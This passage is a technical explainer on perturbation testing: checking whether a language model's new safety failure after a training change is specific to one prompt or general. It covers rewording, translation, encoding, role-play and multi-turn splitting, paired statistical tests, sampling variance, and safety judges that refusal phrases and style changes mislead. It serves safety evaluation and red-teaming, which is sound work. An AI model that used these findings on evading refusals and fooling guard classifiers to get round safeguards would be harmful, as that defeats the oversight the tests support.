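# Perturbation tests for deciding whether a language-model safety failure is input-specific or general

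## What one newly failing prompt leaves undecided

Perturbation testing checks how widely a fault in a language model extends. A tester takes an input on which the model failed, changes it in controlled ways, and records which changed inputs cause the same failure. Each controlled change is a perturbation, and all perturbations of one kind, such as translations, form a perturbation family. The method is most useful after a training change, which is any update to a model's weights, such as fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or a new release. These updates can unintentionally weaken safe behaviour.

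Suppose a request, R, asks for help with something harmful. The earlier model refuses it, but the changed model, given the same words, complies. R then becomes the seed prompt, from which the tester makes all the variations. Before making any, the tester has to read the response, because a missing refusal is not necessarily a safety failure. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a training method OpenAI used for GPT-5 that rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules. A model trained this way may answer R with general, harmless information and no apology. The tester is looking for unsafe compliance, a response that gives the harmful help.

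Suppose the response does give it. The tester has then learned something about one string of text, and very little about the model.

### How a model learns to refuse, and how it stops

Developers usually teach refusal in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample responses, some of which decline harmful requests. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses, and a scoring system rewards those that fit the safety policy. Refusals can be a small part of the training data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a project on the open model Apertus-8B-Instruct in which 91,642 examples of refusing harmful requests carried 4.2% of the weight in supervised training. A second round, on pairs of a better and a worse answer, had only 1,758 pairs about harmful requests, because the model never produced a bad answer to most such requests.

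A model trained on examples like these learns to refuse partly on the basis of phrasing, not just harmfulness. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of harmful training requests and kept the rest of the wording. A Llama 3 model that they had trained to refuse, with ordinary instructions mixed in, refused 71% of these harmless leftovers. As they reworded the leftovers to resemble the originals less and less, the refusal rate fell to 45%. Before the refusal training, it had been under 4% for both. Because these prompts were harmless, the results don't directly show that a harmful request can escape refusal through its phrasing, but Yuan and colleagues report such a case. OpenAI's o3 answered one technical request in full and refused another that sought exactly the same information in slightly more malicious terms.

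Further training can upset this arrangement even when the training data is harmless. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the share of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe response rose from near zero to 85.7%. In one of the models, they then measured at each layer how strongly it favoured words that open a refusal and words that open a compliant answer. The refusal signal had survived the fine-tuning, but the compliance signal had become stronger. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. If that account is right, the model would probably stop refusing first on requests where the two signals were already close, so a loss of refusal could begin narrowly. This is a guess based on the mechanism, and it does not settle how far any particular loss would spread.

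The training data also doesn't show in advance how far the failure on R extends, so the tester has to vary R to find out. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8% of harmful prompts after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but only 49.6% after the same recipe on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. The original safety training may also matter. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training refusal in three models and found that the method changes how the model computes a refusal internally.

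### The possible extents of the failure

In the narrowest case, the failure is an accident of sampling. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the next run of R may end in a refusal. The changed model may instead comply with R as written but refuse the same request in other words. The failure may also depend on the form of the input, appearing whenever the request is in a certain language or inside a fictional role. It may depend on the topic, so that the model helps with fraud, for instance, but still refuses everything about weapons. In the broadest case, the model complies with most harmful requests, whatever their form.

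An input-specific failure largely disappears when the tester varies the seed prompt. A general failure persists across wordings, forms and topics, at a failure rate well above the earlier model's. The failure rate is the share of responses, over a stated set of prompts and runs, that show unsafe compliance. Many failures fall between these two extremes, and they can be general in some dimensions but not in others. A model can fail on R in every wording and language but on no other topic, or on all topics but in only one language, and neither failure can usefully be called more general than the other.

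Averaging scores across different kinds of misaligned behaviour can hide a failure completely. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on subtly harmful medical advice. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of misaligned behaviour, the overall score did not change, although two of the seven shifted clearly. A later test with new questions confirmed a shift towards self-interested behaviour. Settings outside the prompt can also affect the result. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked unaffected until harmful advice made up 90% of the training set, but with reasoning turned off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. A test in one reasoning mode might therefore suggest that a failure is input-specific when a test in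 the other would not.

The developer's response depends on whether the failure is narrow or general. Developers can repair a narrow failure locally, for example by adding training examples similar to the wording or role that triggered it. A general failure calls for reviewing the training change, including its data and settings, and perhaps withdrawing it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests to help decide whether to accept an update or roll it back. The tests run at every change of model and check for weakened refusals, among other faults.

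A developer who patches only R when the loss is general leaves the other failures unfixed. One who mistakes a quirk for a general loss may discard a good update, or add too much refusal training and cause over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In one experiment by Xue and colleagues, refusal training with ordinary instructions mixed in raised refusals on a benchmark of harmless requests from 17% to almost 100%. An easy repair is poor evidence that the fault was small, since Guo and colleagues needed only a few examples to restore refusal in models whose refusal had collapsed.

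### Six ways to vary a request

Six kinds of variation cover most of the possibilities. Five aim to preserve intent, so that the new prompt still asks for what the seed prompt asked for. The sixth, topic substitution, changes the intent on purpose. A harmless seed prompt, "How do I make plum jam?", is enough to show the difference.

| Variation | Example | What the tester holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
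| Rewording | "What are the steps for turning plums into jam?" | Intent, language and directness |
| Translation | The question in Welsh | Intent and, as far as the language allows, tone |
| Encoding | The question in Morse code | The exact words |
| Role-play | A request for a scene in which a cook explains jam-making | The information sought, though not the stated purpose |
| Splitting over several turns | One message about fruit, one about sugar, one about boiling | The information sought in total, though no single message asks for all of it |
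| Topic substitution | "How do I pickle cucumbers?" | The sentence pattern and the level of detail |

If the seed prompt is harmful, the substituted topic also has to be about as harmful as the original. Otherwise the model may refuse only because the new request is more harmful.

Perturbations are meant to preserve a prompt's intent, but a tester has to check that each one does. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, built such checks into a test of school mathematics problems. The test has seven families of perturbations. Six keep the answer the same, and the seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the correct response is to decline. Variations entered the test only after passing a check that they kept the problem's meaning or, in the seventh family, that they had no answer. The four models broke down at different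 degrees of distortion in different families. For example, GPT-4o mini failed on added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled well. A mathematics test cannot show whether refusal behaves similarly, but if it does, testing one family is no substitute for testing the others.

The method comes from behavioural testing of software, which checks how a program responds to inputs without examining how it works inside. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied this to language models with CheckList, which has three types of test. A minimum functionality test checks one simple behaviour on many easy examples. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Swapping one place name for another, for example, changed the output of Google's commercial sentiment analyser in 20.8% of cases. A directional test makes a change that should shift the output in a known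 way. The five intent-preserving variations are invariance tests, with refusal as the output that should stay the same. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, instead used small expert edits that usually change the correct answer. The equivalent here would be a harmless prompt very similar to R, which the model should answer. They advise writing the edits without seeing a model's responses, because the edits otherwise become biased towards that model's quirks. They also concede that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", meaning that they can reveal a fault but cannot prove its absence. The same is true of perturbations of R.

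### Why the earlier model takes the same test

A failure on a variation is evidence against the training change only if the earlier model passes that variation. The earlier model refused R, but the tester can't know whether it would also have refused R in Welsh without running that test. If both models comply, the tester has found an older weakness, which deserves attention but has a different cause.

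Updates also change individual results in both directions. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define a negative flip as a question that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, and note that such flips occur even when an update clearly improves the model overall. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, put 2,000 examination-style questions to Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, ten times each. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points, with the newer model doing reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Neither study concerns refusals, but if refusals behave at all like this, an isolated new failure is an ordinary by-product of updating a model.

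Conversely, a better average can hide a real loss. In a test using the tool described in *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026), a retrained text classifier improved from 46% to 73% accuracy. But among 7,513 examples that both the old and retrained versions classified correctly in their original form, the share still classified correctly after stray spaces were inserted fell from 69% to 45%.

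*RADE* (2026) recommends testing every update on both a persistent set of requests and a fresh one, and warns that a changed outcome is not in itself a failure. According to its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI similarly retested the model on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks.

A paired comparison runs the earlier and the changed model on the same prompts and compares the results prompt by prompt. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this for comparing any two models, because pairing removes the noise that comes from some prompts being harder than others. The usual statistical test for safe-or-unsafe labels is McNemar's.

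Each prompt has one of four outcomes: both models safe, both unsafe, only the new model unsafe, or only the earlier model unsafe. The test ignores the first two because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, prompts on which the models agree carry no information about a difference between them. Let b be the number of prompts that fail only on the new model and c the number that fail only on the earlier one. If the training change made safety neither better nor worse, a prompt that fails on only one model is equally likely to fail on either. In the exact form of the test, which *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses to compare two models of Yiddish, b therefore follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

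Suppose 9 prompts fail only on the new model and 1 fails only on the earlier one. If each of these prompts were equally likely to fail on either model, the split would be like getting nine heads in ten fair coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Eleven of them have at least nine heads (ten with exactly nine and one with all ten), and another 11 have at least nine tails, so the two-sided p-value is 22/1,024, or about 0.02.

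Many studies use a chi-square approximation instead. *Scam2Prompt* (2025), which compares the safety of seven models prompt by prompt, divides (b − c)² by b + c. With counts of 9 and 1, the result is 6.4 and the p-value is near 0.01, about half the exact value. The approximation suits large counts, so the exact test is better for ten divided prompts.

By the same arithmetic, R proves little on its own. One new failure with no change in the other direction gives a p-value of 1. Five new failures with none in the other direction give 0.06, and it takes six to get below the customary 0.05. R should not be counted among the six, since the tester picked it because it failed.

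A large number of changed results is not enough either. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a retest of Claude Opus 5 on 18 flawed problems that it should reject. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second. Seven verdicts changed, four from rejection to non-rejection and three the other way, so the p-value is again 1.

The p-value of 0.02 for 9 against 1 holds only if the prompts are independent, which ten rewordings of R are not. It also measures only the evidence for a change, not its size. The same 9 against 1 is a rise in the failure rate of 40 percentage points among 20 prompts but 0.4 points among 2,000, with the same p-value.

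## Running the same prompt again: chance outputs and grading errors

A paired comparison counts each prompt as safe or unsafe, but a model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on the next. So before changing R, the tester needs to know how often it fails.

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one at random according to a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the software uses the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the less likely tokens rarer, and at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) the software always picks the most likely token. Suppose a token that opens a refusal is nine times as likely as one that opens a compliant answer, and all other tokens have negligible probability. At temperature 1, the compliant opening comes up in 10%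 of runs. Temperature 0.5 squares the ratio to 81 to 1, so the compliant opening comes up in 1.2% of runs. The software generates its random draws from a number called the seed, so a new seed usually gives a different response.

The first test therefore repeats R unchanged, with new seeds, to measure how much the result varies by chance. Suppose R fails in 30% of runs. If a reworded R fails equally often, the model will still refuse it in 70% of single runs, and a tester who ran it once would probably conclude that rewording had removed the failure. The original finding has the same weakness. If both models comply with R 30% of the time, a single run of each has a 21% chance of producing a refusal from the earlier model and compliance from the changed one, which is exactly what the tester saw. Both models need the reruns, and the run that first drew attention to R should not count here either.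 (Fine-tuning has randomness of its own, which reruns of a prompt cannot reveal.)

### How often refusals change by chance

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models on 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled all 70,080 responses as refusal, partial help or compliance. The share of requests that received more than one label across their 20 runs ranged from 18% for Gemma to 28% for Qwen 3.

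Many of these flips were mild, since a change from full refusal to partial help counts as a flip. With only two labels, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial help counted as unsafe, and to 11.4% if it counted as safe. Consistency also varied by topic. For 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs got the same label, but this happened for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. All four models are small, and Larsen leaves open whether larger models respond more consistently.

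Even at temperature 0, an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label between seeds, compared with 19.4% at temperature 1. The seed should not affect greedy decoding, but small differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic can still change a token, and every later token depends on it. Qwen 2.5 gave the same text under all five seeds for only 17.6% of prompts.

A higher temperature makes results less stable, but not always less safe. The compliance rate in Larsen's study was lowest at temperature 1, possibly because some responses were too incoherent to be useful. The tester should therefore run both versions at the same temperature, the one at which people will use the model.

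### What a few runs can miss

Larsen also examined how many runs a prompt needs. Using Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as judge, Larsen drew smaller samples from each prompt's 20 runs and checked whether the most common label in the sample matched the most common label in all 20. The labels matched for 92.5% of prompts with one run and about 95% with three.

These figures are inflated because all 20 runs had the same label in 68% of the prompts, so a sample of any size was bound to match. All the mismatches came from the other 32%, where a single run differed from the majority label almost a quarter of the time.

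A test that matches the majority label can also miss a rare failure. If a model refuses a request 19 times and complies once, the majority label is refusal, and a tester who runs the prompt once and sees a refusal matches that label but misses the failure. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table lists Larsen's agreement rates alongside the chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of runs.

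| Runs per prompt | Agreement with the 20-run majority (Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B) | Chance of seeing at least one failure if 5% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 5% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 96.3% | 23% |
| 10 | 97.8% | 40% |
| 20 | 100%, by construction | 64% |
| 50 | not measured | 92% |

Failures can be much rarer than that. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests, running each request once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests in the single run, and to 74% of them at least once in the 10,000 runs. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. A refusal from the earlier model may therefore mean only that the failure was rare. A training change that makes a rare failure common still makes the model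 less safe.

Broadwater (2026) compared shallow and deep sampling in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*. The test used about 90 prompts from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built on regulations and company policies, with five prompts in each of 18 risk categories. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B answered them. In the shallow condition, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In the deep condition, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

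Every model had fewer failure-free prompts in the deep condition, and failures appeared in many more risk categories. Models with similar scores in the shallow test also had different failure rates over repeated runs. For example, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 in the shallow test and GPT-OSS scored 0.989, but over 100 runs at the same temperature, Gemma's failure rate was 19.5% and GPT-OSS's was 7.8%.

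Depth probably wasn't the only difference behind that last result, and the grading may have differed too. More runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. On the shallow test's scale, Gemma's labels from the 100-run condition average about 0.88, and a gap that large is unlikely to be chance when the prompts and temperature are the same.

In a follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts 5 times each and, separately, 150 times each. Qwen 2.5's overall rate of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Running many prompts a few times each can therefore give a good estimate of the overall failure rate while missing many of the prompts that can fail. For perturbation tests,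 missing those prompts matters more than misjudging the overall rate, because the verdict depends on which variations fail.

Broadwater found that running a prompt more than about 20 to 50 times added little precision to the estimated failure rate. For a true failure rate p and n runs, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is 20%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points with 20 runs, 6 with 50 and 4 with 100. Fifty runs can therefore distinguish a failure rate of 20% from one of 60%, but not from one of 25%. Rare failures require more runs, because 50 runs have about a 60% chance of missing a failure that occurs 1% of the time. The tester needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

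Running R itself 20 to 50 times on each model is a reasonable plan. These runs all test one prompt, so they should count as one result in the paired comparison, and the tester still needs just as many different variations. When there are too many variations to run each one 50 times, Broadwater and Broadwater's results suggest giving extra runs to those most similar in meaning to prompts that have already failed. Among Qwen 2.5 prompts with no failure in the first five runs, the ones most similar to failed prompts were 2.4 times as likely as average to fail later.

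### When the label is wrong

Fifty runs of thirty prompts on two models produce 3,000 responses, so testers usually have another model label them. That judge's labels also vary by chance. Larsen found 154 prompts to which Qwen 2.5 had given exactly the same response five times, and the judge, run at its default temperature of 1, still gave mixed labels for 9 of them.

A judge's ratings also depend on its instructions. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how consistently five models rated texts such as dialogues and summaries. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. With fixed instructions, agreement between repeated runs was 0.89 at a temperature near zero and 0.39 at temperature 0.7. Rewording the instructions lowered agreement to about 0.4 or less, even at the low temperature. None of these tasks concerned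 safety, but it takes little effort to use one set of instructions, at temperature 0, for every response from both models.

Some grading errors come from how a study defines failure. Broadwater's study counted every response that was not both safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. The judge was also told to fail any response to a harmful request that lacked an explicit refusal, even if the response was harmless. This rule would penalise the safe, partly helpful answers that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give. Only 5.4% of Gemma's responses and 1.3% of GPT-OSS's were actually harmful. Most of Gemma's other failures were missing refusals, and most of GPT-OSS's were gibberish. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) likewise found incoherent outputs that an evaluation can score as successful attacks because they contain words from the request and no refusal.

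Repeated runs make false alarms more damaging. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) counts a prompt as unsafe if any of its sampled responses is unsafe. Under that rule, a judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 has a 63% chance of marking a prompt unsafe even if the model refused it all 10,000 times. Angell and colleagues use the same rule, so their figures may be too high.

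*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives grounds for that suspicion. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and more than a fifth turned out to be harmless. Angell and colleagues used the same judge with a stricter threshold. Attack methods that sample very many responses benefited disproportionately from the judge's false alarms. On a balanced subset of these responses, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Because the first judge had flagged every response, the subset was mostly hard cases, so the result is little evidence of how accurate judges are on plain refusals.

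### How wording misleads a judge

Guard models are classifiers that screen text for harmful content, and testers often use them as judges. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) reworded responses and checked whether six guard models changed their verdicts. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, classifying the second refusal as unsafe. Among responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, between 36% and 75%, depending on the guard, had at least one rewording that it rated safe. Under 1% of responses confidently rated safe had a rewording rated unsafe, but this share rose when the rewording imitated a distinctive style, such as legal language or pirate talk, and reached 49% for one small guard.

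These rates are probably somewhat too high. A small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the rewordings and checked that they kept the meaning. On a standard set of sentence pairs, it was right only 64% of the time when it labelled two sentences equivalent, though accepting only its most confident judgments raised that figure. Some of the flips may therefore reflect real changes of meaning.

Refusal phrases can mislead a guard even when the harmful content stays the same. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine guards by adding such phrases to harmful responses. WildGuard was the most affected. For 38% of the harmful responses, at least one of three phrases changed its verdict from harmful to harmless, while neutral sentences did so for under 1%. This is likely because all 10,651 refusals among its training examples of responses to harmful requests were labeled harmless,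 so it could learn to treat refusal language as proof of safety. Two guards trained on more varied safe responses were hardly affected.

A training change may alter how a model writes as well as which requests it complies with. If the new version apologises but still complies, a judge that relies on refusal language will miss the failure.

Errors of this kind can also create a false pattern across perturbation families. Suppose the changed model fails on 20% of prompts in both English and Welsh. The judge detects 95% of the harmful responses in English but only 60% in Welsh, and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones in both. If p is the true failure rate, s the share of harmful responses the judge detects, and f the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, the measured failure rate is ps + (1 − p)f, which is 20.6% in English and 13.6% in Welsh. The tester would conclude that translation had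 removed about a third of the failures, although the model failed equally often in both languages.

Role-play carries a similar risk, since it changes the style of the response. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to features such as output style could raise the share of harmful responses a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Topic substitution is also affected because, according to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), judges are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A model that fails equally on both topics may therefore appear to fail mainly on violence.

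### Human labels for each perturbation family

Two validation studies show that a tester cannot guess whether a judge will more often flag harmless responses or miss harmful ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), which concerns models that take audio input, people labelled 500 responses and found that the judge had wrongly flagged 43 and missed 3. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 responses and found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10.

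The remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from both models in each perturbation family. *SARSteer* is a good template. Its sample covered every model, with and without the safeguard under test, and the annotators did not know which model or condition a response came from or how the judge had labelled it. The sample also has to include responses the judge labelled safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* covered only flagged responses, so it could measure false alarms but not misses.

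Annotators need to use the tester's definition of failure. The annotators in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Some of those responses would not count as failures in a test for unsafe compliance, which requires actual harmful help.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how often it errs in each perturbation family. Broadwater and Broadwater checked their judge against 200 human labels and found 80% agreement, but a sample of that size, split across six perturbation families and two models, leaves about 17 responses for each combination. If people find 20 harmful responses in one family and the judge misses 2, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%.

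With good estimates of s and f for a family, the tester can correct the measured rate m by computing (m − f)/(s − f), which turns the Welsh figure of 13.6% back into 20%. If only a few responses have been labelled, s and f are too uncertain for a reliable correction, and having people label every response in that family is safer.

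## Paraphrasing: 370 harmful requests in five forms

After measuring how often R fails as written, the tester rewords it. If the failure then disappears, it was specific to the original wording, but the training change didn't necessarily cause it. Models that haven't just been retrained may also refuse a request in one wording and comply in another.

Until recently, evidence on how a prompt's form affects a model's results came mainly from tests of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a finding that formatting alone changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. It treats the same effect on safety scores as a concern that still needs testing. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, giving 370 harmful requests, each in five forms, to GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o,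 Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The requests came from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and covered physical harm, cyber-abuse, fraud and violent wrongdoing.

### Writing the forms in advance

A language model can write the rewordings, but a safety-trained one may refuse to reword a harmful request or may soften it. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a refusal benchmark with 20 styles of rewording, used GPT-4 to write its slang, dialect and role-play versions, among others, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applied all 20 styles to 17 systems. Using the tested model itself is worse, because the result then depends on how well it rewords as well as on how safely it answers. In a paired comparison, the earlier and the changed model would also answer different prompts.

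Zhou and colleagues therefore fixed every wording beforehand and sent the same text to all five models. Besides the original English, each request had four forms:

- The paraphrase came from Google Translate, which turned the request into a distant language, such as Japanese or Finnish, and back into English. A similarity check flagged results that had barely changed or had changed too much.
- The translation was in Chinese.
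- The mixed form kept the English sentence but put its noun phrases into Chinese.
- The indirect framing turned the request into a hypothetical or roundabout question. Translation software cannot do this, so DeepSeek-V3 wrote these.

Three of the four forms rely on the same translation software, so they are less varied than four unrelated forms would be. DeepSeek-V3 was also one of the five models tested, so its own results on the indirect framing are harder to interpret.

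Every model answered at temperature 0, with responses cut off at 256 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer made none of the tested models, judged separately whether each response refused and whether it gave usable harmful help. A response can do neither, for instance by offering general, harmless information. A simple keyword detector labelled under 1% of the responses unsafe and missed most of the failures the judge found.

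To check the judge, one person labelled 185 responses without seeing its labels. Agreement on unsafe compliance (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.86 overall, with 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixed form. The judge was therefore not much worse on Chinese and the mixed form than on English, though each form's figure rests on 55 to 75 responses labelled by one person. GPT-4o also judged 250 responses and flagged 19 as unsafe, while Claude, the original judge, flagged 21. The absolute failure rates are less certain, because *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found that rewording the instructions given to the same Claude model can change measured rates by up to 24 points.

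### No form is generally worse, but many requests fail in some form

Comparing each of the four new forms with the original wording on each of the five models gives 20 McNemar tests. Even if wording had no effect, one of these would be expected to give a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Zhou and colleagues applied Holm's correction, under which the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, and the threshold rises slightly for each subsequent one. Six of the 20 comparisons passed, and in five of them the new form lowered unsafe compliance. The exception was GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where the responses to 24 requests changed from safe to unsafe and 2 changed from unsafe to safe.

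Zhou and colleagues also counted new failures, meaning requests that a model answered safely in the original wording but unsafely in at least one other form. These made up between 5% and 13% of the 370 requests, depending on the model, so rewording seems to do more harm than the results above suggest.

| Model | Unsafe in the original wording | Unsafe in each of the other forms | Unsafe in at least one of the five forms | New failures |
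|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 7.3–13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 4.3–7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.8–15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 6.5–14.3% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 6.8–20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

Both findings can be true because they are based on different counts. A McNemar test compares the number of requests that became unsafe with the number that became safe. If ten requests change in each direction, the failure rate stays the same and the test shows no significant difference, even though there are ten new failures. When several forms each add a few different requests, the number of requests that fail in at least one form grows, even if no single form significantly raises the failure rate.

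Gemini 2.5 Pro, the clearest case, failed on 55 requests in the original wording. Every other form produced fewer failures, and three of them produced about half as many. But 48 requests that were safe in the original wording became unsafe in at least one other form, so 103 requests failed in some form. A tester who looked only at average rates would conclude that rewording protects this model, even though it had the most new failures of the five models.

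The tests could also have missed real effects. In half of the comparisons, the two forms gave different results on 26 or fewer requests. With 26 such requests, a split of 21 to 5 passes the corrected threshold, but 20 to 6 does not. So the 14 non-significant comparisons are weak evidence that those forms make no difference.

The count of new failures is biased in the other direction because it can only grow as forms are added. On average, a single form produced failures on about half of the requests that failed in at least one form. Two models can be compared on this measure only if both were tested on the same forms.

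### Chance as an explanation

Testing five forms also gives a model five chances to fail at random. To see how much this mattered, Zhou and colleagues ran the original wording of each request five times at temperature 0 on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. If chance were producing the new failures, some requests that got a safe response the first time should have got an unsafe one on a repeat. None of the 370 did on either model, which puts the true rate below about 1%. For DeepSeek-V3, the safety label never changed even though 98% of the repeats differed in their text.

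Larsen, by contrast, found that an average of 7.8% of prompts changed label between runs at temperature 0. Larsen's models were smaller, and the labels included partial help, so there were more ways for a label to change. The zero result therefore probably doesn't hold for every model, and Zhou and colleagues did not run the control on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the most new failures.

Temperature 0 can also make a failure look more input-specific than it is. Suppose that only two openings are possible, and that under the original wording the model gives 55% probability to the refusal and 45% to the compliant answer. A paraphrase reverses these figures. At temperature 0, the model refuses the original every time and complies with the paraphrase every time, so the failure looks completely dependent on wording. At temperature 1, the two wordings would fail in 45% and 55% of runs, and the tester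 would see that the model often complies with either one. Zhou and colleagues' results show that wording changed the label, but not how much it changed the underlying failure rate. Measuring that change for R requires repeated runs of each rewording at the temperature people will use.

### Why the earlier model is the benchmark

None of these results comes from comparing two versions of a model. The wording-dependent failures appeared in five ordinary models, so finding one in a changed model is not evidence that the change caused it.

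Judging R by whether its failure survives rewording is also unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 55 requests in English and on 24 in the mixed form, so at least 31 of the 55 became safe when Chinese noun phrases replaced the English ones. A tester who picked one of the 55 at random as a seed prompt would more often than not have seen its failure disappear. By contrast, 26 of GPT-4o mini's 28 original failures persisted in Chinese. No fixed survival rate can therefore separate input-specific from general failures across models and forms.

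Choosing R because the model failed on it also biases the test. The result can only stay unsafe or become safe, so rewording the prompt tends to make the model look better. Rewording prompts that the model refused tends to make it look worse, for the same reason. A fair test needs both kinds of prompt, chosen without regard to how the changed model answered them, and both models' results on every form.

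Suppose the earlier model refused R but complied with 3 of 30 rewordings, while the changed model complies with R and with 4 of the 30. The change has probably just shifted which wordings the model complies with. If the changed model instead complies with 20 of the 30, its refusal of this request has become much weaker. Even that result is little evidence about other requests, because all 30 rewordings are of the same request.

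How closely the two models' failures should match depends on how the models are related. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, built 150 small models to test this. They took base models from 75 separate runs of pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, and gave two copies of each the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy. They then sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how often it failed to refuse each prompt.

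Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data also differed. If larger models behave similarly, a release built on a new pretraining run will fail on a somewhat different set of prompts even if its safety training is just as good. A fine-tuned version of the earlier model would be less likely to change in this way, so a cluster of new failures in it is better evidence that the change in training had an effect.

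The order of the safety examples had little effect on which prompts failed, but it accounted for an estimated 19% of the differences between models in overall failure rate. Reordering the same examples is a much milder change than fine-tuning on new ones, so the 0.984 is closer to an upper limit than to a typical value for an update.

### Harmless prompts and instability in both directions

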